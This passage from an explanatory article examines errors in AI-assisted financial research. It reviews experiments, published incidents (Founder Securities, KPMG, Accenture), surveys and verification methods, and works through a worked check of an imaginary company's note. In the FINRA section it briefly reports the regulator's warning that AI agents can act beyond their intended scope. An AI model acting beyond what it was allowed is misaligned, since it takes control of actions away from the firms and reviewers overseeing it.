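| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
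| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT gave the assisted teams no measurable advantage, and they found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The size of that gap is uncertain because the number of errors found varied widely between teams. The simple comparison is only just significant (p = 0.049), though the evidence is stronger after adjusting for differences such as skill and team size (p = 0.006). Results also differed greatly within the human-only condition, where teams that used the statistics program Stata found more major errors than every other group.

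Teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. The adjusted estimates are about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. AI-led teams didn't report significantly more false errors than the others, so their main weakness was finding so few real ones.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind would help only slowly. If each team misses a share $m$ of the errors and the teams' misses are independent, then $k$ teams together miss

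$$m^k$$

With $m=0.78$, two teams miss 61% of errors and three miss 47%. It would take ten teams to get below 10%. Real reviewers would do worse, because an error that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the next. These were coding errors, however, and a wrong margin in an analyst's note should be much easier to find if someone checks it against the filing.

The 37% success rate comes from 2024 models. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) states a very different conclusion in its title, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, as too easy for the best agents. But reproducing a result is easier than detecting faults in it. Code that merges two datasets wrongly may run without warning and produce exactly the number in the article. Gao and Xiao's agents found overstated claims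 in five of the ten papers they re-examined, so current models may also be much better at detecting faults. Repeating the 2024 experiment with current agents would show whether people are still better at this.

### Richer reports, worse forecasts

Financial analysts do all three jobs at once when they write with AI, and their forecasts provide a later test of accuracy. *Generative AI for Analysts* uses the 2023 launch of an AI platform by FactSet, a financial data company, as a natural experiment. This means that the researchers, Xue, Zhang and Zhu, did not assign the tool to anyone. They compared how reports that drew on FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period:

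$$\text{effect}=\left(Y^{F}_{\text{after}}-Y^{F}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(Y^{O}_{\text{after}}-Y^{O}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is an average outcome, such as the forecast error. $F$ stands for reports that used FactSet and $O$ for the others. The subtraction removes changes that affected all analysts, such as a volatile year for earnings. It doesn't remove a change that affected only FactSet's users at the same time, so a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

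After the launch, the FactSet reports came out faster, used 40% more distinct information sources, covered 34% more topics and made 25% more use of advanced methods. But their forecast errors rose by 59%. An increase of that size would turn a typical error of 10 cents in an earnings-per-share forecast into one of about 16 cents.

A reviewer who judged these reports by their breadth would have thought they had improved. Xue, Zhang and Zhu attribute the errors to the difficulty of combining so much information, since the AI-assisted reports gave a more even mix of good and bad news. The effect was larger for analysts with more demands on their attention. To test this explanation, the researchers had a machine make forecasts from essentially the same information, and its accuracy did not fall. The reports also contained equally useful signals about the companies, which counts against the idea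 that the AI had simply filled them with bad text.

Another possible explanation is that analysts published AI-assisted reports without reviewing them properly. The researchers reject this too, but finished reports are only indirect evidence of how carefully anyone read the drafts. The result also concerns tools from 2023, and an analyst could ask a current model to weigh the evidence as well as collect it.

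*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that when GPT forecast earnings, it paid attention to much the same parts of company announcements as people do, but this did not always go with more accurate forecasts. A reader who recognises familiar reasoning in a forecast may therefore trust it more than its record justifies. The paper also suggests that AI may move the hard part of an analyst's work from processing information to evaluating the model's output.

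### Accepting a wrong answer

Skilled professionals sometimes accept a wrong conclusion from a model that they would have avoided alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave some of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. To answer correctly, the consultants had to notice details in interview notes that changed how to read the figures in a spreadsheet.

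About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct conclusion. About 70% of those with GPT-4 did, and only about 60% of those who had also received a short training session on using it. The consultants had all the material they needed to notice the mistake. The researchers chose the problem because the model was weak at it, so the drop is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, and the consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities. The experiment does show that experts may fail to overrule the model when it is wrong.

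The reproduction experiment offers a smaller sign of misplaced confidence. In focus groups held in April 2025, members of AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work. But AI-assisted teams had taken 93 minutes on average to reproduce the results, compared with 82 for human-only teams. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT saved time. The 25 participants already knew the main results when the focus groups met, and some may have been thinking of particular tasks that did go faster, such as writing routine code.

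### A meeting on the wrong date

In June 2026 the Chinese brokerage Founder Securities published a property report by two named analysts. It said that an executive meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, had discussed housing on 7 June 2026 and called for new measures to reduce unsold stock and steady the market. The *Economic Information Daily* (2026), in *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙”*, checked the government's website and found that the wording came from a meeting on 7 June 2024. The State Council held no executive meeting on 7 June 2026, and the nearest one, two days earlier, did not deal with property.

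An expert in Chinese housing could easily have missed that the passage gave the wrong year, because the policies were real and the language was official. The error mattered because an investor might treat a two-year-old policy as new support for property shares. One small clue was that 7 June 2026 was a Sunday.

The cause of the mistake is not established. The *Economic Information Daily* reported that people in the industry widely suspected AI, because models often produce complete and fluent passages with a wrong date. They thought an analyst might have used an AI tool to collect material from the web and not checked it. But a person could have made the same mistake by copying an old notice and assuming it was new.

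Few brokers seem to have had rules that would have caught it. *中证协报告* (*Securities Times*, October 2026) describes a report by the Securities Association of China on the industry's research business in 2025. The association found that brokers had generally not defined where analysts could use AI in research, and had no requirements for material that AI supplied. The findings that the newspaper reported include no percentage. Some analysts had publicly used false AI-generated content without verifying it. The association recommended internal controls on AI-generated content, including a ban on using it unchecked.

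### KPMG and Accenture

Two large consultancies had similar problems with their references in 2026. GPTZero revealed both cases. The company sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so it has a commercial reason to find such cases and to blame AI for them.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined an October 2025 KPMG report about customer experience and AI agents. Only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or false details, and 12 were too vague to match to anything. GPTZero describes 40 of the titles as fake, but many loosely paraphrase the title of a real page, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 sources were invented.

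The company's investigators also checked whether the sources supported the claims. Of the 33 citations they could match, 12 supported the claim, 7 supported part of it and 14 did not support it. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 faulty ones, though five is too few for more than a rough comparison. The footnote for one of the accurate citations seems to have been placed two paragraphs too late. A reviewer who had only corrected the titles would have left most of the unsupported claims in place.

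Refuting some of these claims required little expertise. KPMG's report said a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but cited a press release from 2019, years before companies could buy them. The "agents" in its source on a Dutch telecoms company were people.

GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations before publication. KPMG removed the report and told City AM that it was reviewing the circumstances and expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include human oversight to validate content and verify sources (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*). According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times confirmed the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them.

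The Accenture case, from November, is less clear. GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers, but only one of the papers is an official Accenture publication. That 2025 paper on agriculture, written with IE University in Spain, had 15 of its 89 citations flagged. The other two were research papers that Accenture staff had posted online. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) notes that GPTZero also flags real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author, so not all 31 are non-existent studies.

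Accenture attributed the errors in the agriculture paper to "human error" and said it had found no evidence of AI hallucinations. It declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion but promised a corrected version. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources and would correct any confirmed errors. GPTZero acknowledges that its tools can't prove anyone used AI.

According to Tech Times UK, one passage in the paper claimed that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but the study it cited was about Africa. A reviewer could have found this mistake by opening the study, whether a model or a person made it.

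### What firms believe about their own errors

Published scandals can't show how common such errors are, because nobody counts the ones that go unnoticed. In Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), a press release from September, 62% of respondents said an AI-generated error had reached a client. Macabacus sells software for creating and checking financial models and presentations. It surveyed its own users, and the release doesn't give the number who replied.

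The figure reflects what respondents believed, and no one verified the errors. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, gives more of the results and describes the question more broadly, as whether respondents believed that an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. A mistake that a manager saw before the client did would therefore count. The other 38% were confident that no errors had got through, which is also an unverified belief.

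Many of the 62% had no particular error in mind. Randall reports that 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed", but it is unclear from the wording whether this is 46% of all respondents or of the 62%. The share of all respondents who knew or felt sure of an error is 16% if the 46% refers to everyone, and about 33% if it refers to the 62%.

The survey also found that AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff. Junior staff often produce the first draft and are best placed to catch errors early, but this added confidence may make them less inclined to look for them.

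In a May 2026 survey by Workiva, which sells corporate reporting software, 26% of executives said internal audits of AI use had found errors that had already reached investors, other outside audiences or the board, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. These are self-reports from a commercially sponsored survey, but errors found by an audit are better evidence than suspected errors. In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output in annual reports would be accurate without any human review.

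### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need access to the sources, because without them they cannot check a draft's claims. In the 2024 experiment, the teams that could not see the article, code or data themselves found the fewest errors, although they also had to depend on ChatGPT for everything else. Access depends partly on how precisely the draft cites its sources. Twelve of KPMG's citations were so vague that a specialist investigator could not identify the source.

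Checking also takes time and money. Brodeur and colleagues cite estimates of about $365 for reproducing one economics study and $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before a client receives it. For a report with 50 figures and 40 references, half an hour allows 20 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to open a filing and find the right table.

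AI makes this shortage worse when it speeds up writing more than reading. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026), teams used several AI tools to produce an empirical paper to a deadline. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Members also worked in private chats, which made it hard to follow each other's work. This was a small pilot without a comparison group, but losing track of colleagues' work is a familiar problem in offices, where two analysts may each assume that the other has checked the revenue figures.

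Different errors take different expertise to catch. Almost anyone can check a date against a government website. A reviewer needs a sense of scale to notice that a total is impossible. AB magazine, published by the accountants' body ACCA, argues that an analytical review, which tests whether figures are consistent with what a reviewer would expect, would have exposed a $200 billion error in a report by EY Canada. Spotting an unsupported causal claim, as in the Norvale example, requires an understanding of the business. If a firm gives all these checks to one senior reviewer, that person may spend too much time on dates and too little on the argument.

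There is less direct evidence about responsibility, because none of these experiments varied who had to answer for a claim. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people in the AI conditions may have shifted some responsibility to the model. Their participants also became co-authors regardless of how many errors they found, so they had little to lose by missing one. Signing a whole report doesn't solve this. Two analysts signed the Founder Securities report, but their signatures don't show that either of them opened the government notice. If one of them had been responsible for checking that sentence against the notice, they would probably have noticed the year 2024.

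## How to check AI-written financial research before use

The right check depends on the type of claim. A title search can expose an invented reference but won't reveal a wrong profit margin. The first step is therefore to list each claim in the draft separately, with the document that should support it. The short sentence "Revenue rose 12% to $412 million" contains two claims, and one can be wrong while the other is right.

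Suppose that in April 2026 a chatbot writes this note about Halden Tools, an imaginary manufacturer:

> Halden Tools increased its revenue by 12% in 2025, to $412 million, and earned an operating profit of $49.4 million. Its new online shop drove the growth. On 14 March 2026 the company announced a $30 million share buyback, which should support the share price. Orlen and Tasker's 2021 article "Buybacks and Returns at Mid-Sized Toolmakers" found that such buybacks raise returns. We expect revenue of $461 million in 2026.

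The reviewer has Halden's 10-K for 2025. It shows revenue of $412 million, up from $380 million in 2024, and an operating profit of $49.4 million.

### References

The reviewer first confirms that the cited work exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in conference papers on language technology, describes a manual procedure that would also work in finance. The researchers started with any identifying details in the reference, such as a DOI, a link or page numbers. If these were missing or insufficient, they searched for the title. They classed a reference as invented if they found no corresponding paper, or found a similar one but at least two key details matched no reliable source.

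That rule is deliberately lenient toward authors. A citation with a real title but false co-authors would pass, since only one detail is wrong. Someone checking a draft before use should correct even one wrong detail.

A search for Orlen and Tasker's article finds nothing. The reviewer should look for studies of the question, including any that found no effect, or delete the sentence. Just swapping in a real article on buybacks would be a mistake, because nobody has yet shown that research supports the claim.

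If the work exists, the reviewer opens it, finds the passage that supports the claim, and notes the page and the companies and years the study covers. This takes longer than a title search, but it is the only way to catch a real source that doesn't support the claim. GPTZero found this problem with many of KPMG's citations.

### Figures and calculations

To trace a figure, the reviewer finds it in the filing and compares the value, unit, period and company with those in the draft, since any one of them can be wrong even when the others are right. The reviewer should also check whether the company has since restated the figure.

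It isn't enough to find the same number somewhere in the filing. Halden's 10-K does contain "12.0%", but as the operating margin:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{49.4}{412}\approx 12.0\%\qquad\text{growth}=\frac{412-380}{380}\approx 8.4\%$$

A reviewer can find the error in a few seconds by recalculating the growth rate from the two revenue figures. A reviewer who only searched the document for "12" might think the note was right.

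Tracing and recalculating catch different mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models questions about excerpts from the filings of large US companies, then examined the wrong answers that each model repeated every time. In 38% to 53% of them, depending on the model, the working contained all the right inputs but the result was wrong, for instance because the model had used the wrong operation, which tracing the inputs won't reveal. Another 27% to 38% left out a necessary input, as when a model reads the wrong line or year. Repeating the arithmetic won't reveal that kind of mistake.

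Correcting one figure may also change others. The note's forecast of $461 million is $412 million plus another 12%. At 8.4% growth, it would be $447 million. If an analyst extended the forecast to five years, 12% growth would give revenue of $726 million instead of $617 million, which is 18% too high.

### Dates and policy statements

To check a date, the reviewer opens the original announcement, because a web page that repeats old news may carry a new date. Companies usually publish the original as a press release or regulatory filing, while governments and central banks usually post a notice on their own websites. For policy statements, the reviewer should also check whether the measure is proposed, in force or lapsed.

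Halden's press release is dated 14 March 2025, and the company completed the buyback that December. The buyback therefore gives investors no reason to expect further support for the shares in 2026. As in the Founder Securities report, the day and month are right but the year is wrong.

### Code, forecasts and explanations

If a draft reports statistical results, the reviewer should rerun the code in a fresh session, starting from the original data rather than a file the model cleaned, since the cleaning may have introduced errors. A matching result shows only that the code produces the reported numbers, so the reviewer also has to check how the code defines the sample and the variables.

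The reviewer then counts every test anyone ran, including those the draft leaves out, because a p-value means little without that number. The count should come from a saved log of the code that ran, since an agent's summary may describe a search for significant results as routine checking.

Reviewers should judge a model's forecasting ability only on outcomes after its training cutoff, since its training data may include earlier ones. To do this, they need to know which version made the forecasts. A firm can build a suitable record by saving each new forecast with its date and model version, then scoring it when the outcome is known. Halden's note has no such record, so the reviewer can check only the forecast's arithmetic and assumptions.

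Explanations are harder to check because they often fit the facts that prompted them. The reviewer should write down what else would be true if the explanation were right, before checking whether it is. If the online shop drove Halden's growth, online sales should account for most of the extra $32 million. Suppose a sales breakdown in the 10-K, which the chatbot didn't use, shows that online sales rose by $6 million. The shop then directly accounts for less than a fifth of the growth, and even less if some online customers would otherwise have bought from a dealer.

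The reviewer's list now looks like this:

| Claim in the note | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $412 million | Matches the 10-K | Keep |
| Revenue grew by 12% | 12% is the operating margin | Change to 8.4% |
| Operating profit was $49.4 million | Matches the 10-K | Keep |
| The online shop drove the growth | Online sales rose by only $6 million | Delete or rewrite |
| Halden announced a buyback on 14 March 2026 | The announcement dates from 2025 | Correct the year and drop the conclusion about the share price |
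| Orlen and Tasker found that buybacks raise returns | No such article | Delete, or research the question |
| Revenue will be $461 million in 2026 | Rests on the wrong growth rate | Recalculate and state the assumption |

### Why spot checks can mislead

A busy reviewer may check a few claims and trust the rest if those are correct. Suppose a longer note contains 40 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The probability of at least one error is

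$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 55\%$$

A chatbot that gets 98% of claims right would therefore produce a faulty note more often than a clean one.

A small sample will usually miss the errors. If 2 of the 40 claims are wrong and the reviewer picks 5 at random, the chance of missing both is

$$\frac{35\times 34}{40\times 39}\approx 76\%$$

The reviewer would have to check 31 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, so it makes sense to check the other nine as well.

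Sampling is more useful for judging a firm's whole output over several months. If 5% of all claims are wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen claims are all correct is $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n=59$:

$$0.95^{59}\approx 4.8\%$$

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the firm needs to check about 59 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If it finds one, it needs to extend the sample to 93 claims and find no more.

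These calculations assume independent errors, but in practice errors cluster. In Halden's note, one wrong growth rate also produced a wrong forecast. At the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more notes free of errors, but the faulty notes contain more errors.

The sample also has to be random. In the FAITH tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at copying figures from a single cell than at comparing periods. A reviewer who checked only copied figures would overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

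### How well automatic checks work

An automatic check's hit rate is the share of errors it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags by mistake. Both are necessary because a program that flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate. Except for the 94%, the rates in this table are calculated from published results.

| Check | Material | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
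|---|---|---|---|
| Reference matching | 100 invented references | 94% | Not measured |
| Eight repeated answers, Qwen3-8B | Questions on filings | 38% | 9% |
| Eight repeated answers, Gemma-2-9B | Questions on filings | 56% | 15% |
| Eight repeated answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions on filings | 86% | 50% |
| Internal-state detector, most suspect fifth of answers | Questions on filings, same three models | 38% to 45% | 8% to 9% |
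| Language model as checker | Answers about filings, mostly with planted errors | 78% | About 3% |

The 94% figure comes from *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes a program that looks up references in the Semantic Scholar database. The researchers tested it only on 100 references known to be fabricated, all of which peer reviewers at NeurIPS had missed, so they couldn't measure how often it flags genuine references by mistake.

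*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini with web search judged 8 of 75 references to be real after the paper's software had classed them all as invented. This share of false alarms depends on how many of the references checked are invented. Suppose a program catches 94% of invented references and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If a fifth of the references are invented, as in a bad chatbot draft, about 18% of those it flags will be real. If only 2% are invented, as in a typical posted paper, about 72% will be.

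*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* covers five citation-checking tools and finds that they often give useful early warnings. But they sometimes extract references wrongly, rely on databases with missing or incomplete records, and can give inconsistent results. Finance papers may be especially hard to check, since they often cite company reports and central-bank notes that academic databases don't cover. A flagged citation may therefore be real, so it is worth searching for by hand.

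#### Repeated answers

Wang tested repetition by having each model answer a question once and then eight more times. An alarm in the table means that at least one repeat disagreed with the first answer. Results varied widely between models. Llama changed its answers often, so the check caught most of its errors but also flagged half of its correct answers. Qwen repeated most of its errors all eight times, so the check missed them.

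When repeated answers disagree, it is worth opening the filing, since more than half of the answers with any disagreement were wrong. But even when all eight repeats matched the first answer, 15% to 23% of the answers were wrong. The grading also accepted answers that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because filings and answers often express the same figure differently, so the test shows little about whether repetition catches errors in units.

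#### Detectors that read a model's internal state

As a model writes, each layer of its network calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Wang trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether an answer is correct:

$$m=\sigma(w\cdot\bar h+b)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the activations over the answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. The weights $w$ and $b$ come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A human reviewer checks the answers with the lowest scores first.

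When reviewers could read only a fifth of the answers, the probe's ranking led them to 45% of Qwen's errors, compared with 37% when Qwen was asked whether its own answers were true and 20% for a random choice. The probe helped most with answers the model had repeated all eight times. Given one right and one wrong answer of this kind, it ranked the wrong one as more suspect 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% for the best single signal from the model's output and 50% for chance. Part of the probe's success may come from surface features of the text, because a probe on an untrained network reached about 63% in a pilot test covering all answers.

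Few analysts could use such a detector today. It needs the model's activations, which a firm can read only if it runs the model itself, so it won't work with a commercial chatbot. The probe also did clearly worse when Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another. The tests covered only numerical answers from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

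#### A second model as checker

A firm can also give the draft and the filing to another language model and ask whether the filing supports each claim. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested this on PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about SEC filings with excerpts of up to 30,000 tokens. They had a model write answers with nine types of error, confirmed in a separate step which answers were false, and asked a checker to identify them. These are the shares of false answers it missed:

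| Type of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory claims | 5.3% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Dates and periods | 11.1% |
| Names | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inferences | 26.4% |
| Reasoning errors | 38.2% |
| Errors in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

The remaining two types fell between names and reasoning errors. The figure for dates is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives the same checker 100% accuracy on them. The general pattern is still plausible, because a checker can compare a number directly with the filing, while a faulty inference may use only correct facts. The checker therefore saves the reviewer more work on figures than on arguments.

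About 89% of the test answers were false, so a program that called every answer false would have been more accurate than the checker, which scored 80.2% overall. The checker's false-alarm rate of about 3% is based on only about 430 correct answers.

The researchers then built a version that decides whether an answer is false before naming the type of error. Its accuracy was 95.6%, but it named the right type for only 56.1% of the false answers. The researchers also instructed it to compare each answer with the correct one, which a reviewer with a real draft doesn't have.

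Chen and colleagues also found that the checker caught small edits more reliably than answers that were further from the truth. In PHANTOM's original data, false answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a program could score well by flagging long answers without checking them against the filing. Before relying on a checker, a firm should test it on its own reports, with a few planted errors and many correct claims.

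### When two models agree

Chatbots from different companies can give the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is not a reliable check. The models are trained on many of the same texts and may misread the same filing in the same way. In the FAITH tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same wrong figure for the shopping-centre payment.

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 questions, and they will often give different wrong answers. Agreement would then be strong evidence. Now suppose that 60 of the questions mislead both models into the same wrong answer, and each gets a different 40 wrong as well. They agree on 920 answers, of which 60 are wrong:

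$$\frac{60}{920}\approx 6.5\%$$

Agreement between the two models has reduced the error rate only from 10% to 6.5%. The 60 is an assumption, and Wang's results can't replace it with a measured figure because they come from repeated runs of one model at a time. Comparing the answer with the filing avoids this problem because a figure in an audited table doesn't depend on what either model learned. This check fails if the filing is wrong, as Norvale's uncorrected 10-K was.

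### What regulators and journals ask

The Securities Association of China recommends that brokers check AI output for truth, logic and compliance, according to the *Securities Times*. It also proposes a ban on using unverified AI output, which covers data, opinions, market projections and research conclusions, so tracing only the numbers would not be enough. The recommendations appear in a statistical report that the association sent to brokers in October 2026, and the newspaper does not describe them as binding.

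The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) states that its existing rules, including those on supervision, record-keeping and communications, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker is therefore still responsible for a misleading report if a chatbot wrote it.

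The report also lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including testing a model's accuracy, saving prompts and outputs, recording which version was used when, and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors. The saved records would help a reviewer with several checks. For instance, a reviewer needs to know the model version to tell which forecasts came after its training cutoff.

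FINRA found that its members use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information. Checking this output only for factual errors may not be enough, because an accurate summary can still leave out a crucial caveat.

FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In the new edition, FINRA warns that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors and act beyond their intended scope. In research, an agent might misread a company's revenue, use the wrong figure in a valuation and then base a recommendation on it. FINRA's suggestions include detailed activity logs, which would let a reviewer find the step where the error began.

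Finance journals set their own policies on AI use, such as the *Journal of Finance*'s fact-checking rule for referees who use AI. Authors should read the current policy of the journal they are submitting to and record how they used AI, in case the journal asks.

Many firms seem to have little of this in place. In the Macabacus survey, only 23% of firms had comprehensive safeguards, which Macabacus defines as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and structured review. Randall reports that 36% of the respondents who used AI at least weekly worked at firms with no safeguards.

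### Cost and which claims to check first

At three minutes per claim, checking a note with 40 claims takes two hours. When there isn't time for that, the reviewer can rank the claims by how much expected harm each minute of checking could prevent:

$$\text{priority}=\frac{p\times h}{t}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $h$ the harm if it is, and $t$ the minutes needed to check it. For Halden's note, a reviewer might estimate:

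| Claim | Chance of error | Harm (0 to 100) | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 10% | 100 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Date of the buyback | 5% | 60 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Cause of the growth | 40% | 50 | 30 | 0.7 |
| Reference on buybacks | 20% | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |

The inputs are rough guesses, but they make the reviewer's reasoning explicit. Revenue growth comes first because the forecast depends on it and the check is quick. The explanation is the claim most likely to be wrong, but it ranks third because testing it takes half an hour. If the case for buying the shares depended on the online shop, an error in the explanation would do more harm, and the explanation would move up the list.

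Users can save reviewers some time by telling the model to give the filing, page and table row for every figure as it drafts. The model may get these wrong too, but the reviewer will notice as soon as they open the page. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes software that checks a paper's references within seconds on an ordinary laptop. It runs offline, so a firm can use it on a confidential draft without sending the text to anyone else.

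If two of the first ten claims in a forty-claim note are wrong, an analyst may finish sooner by rewriting the note from the filing than by checking and correcting the remaining thirty.
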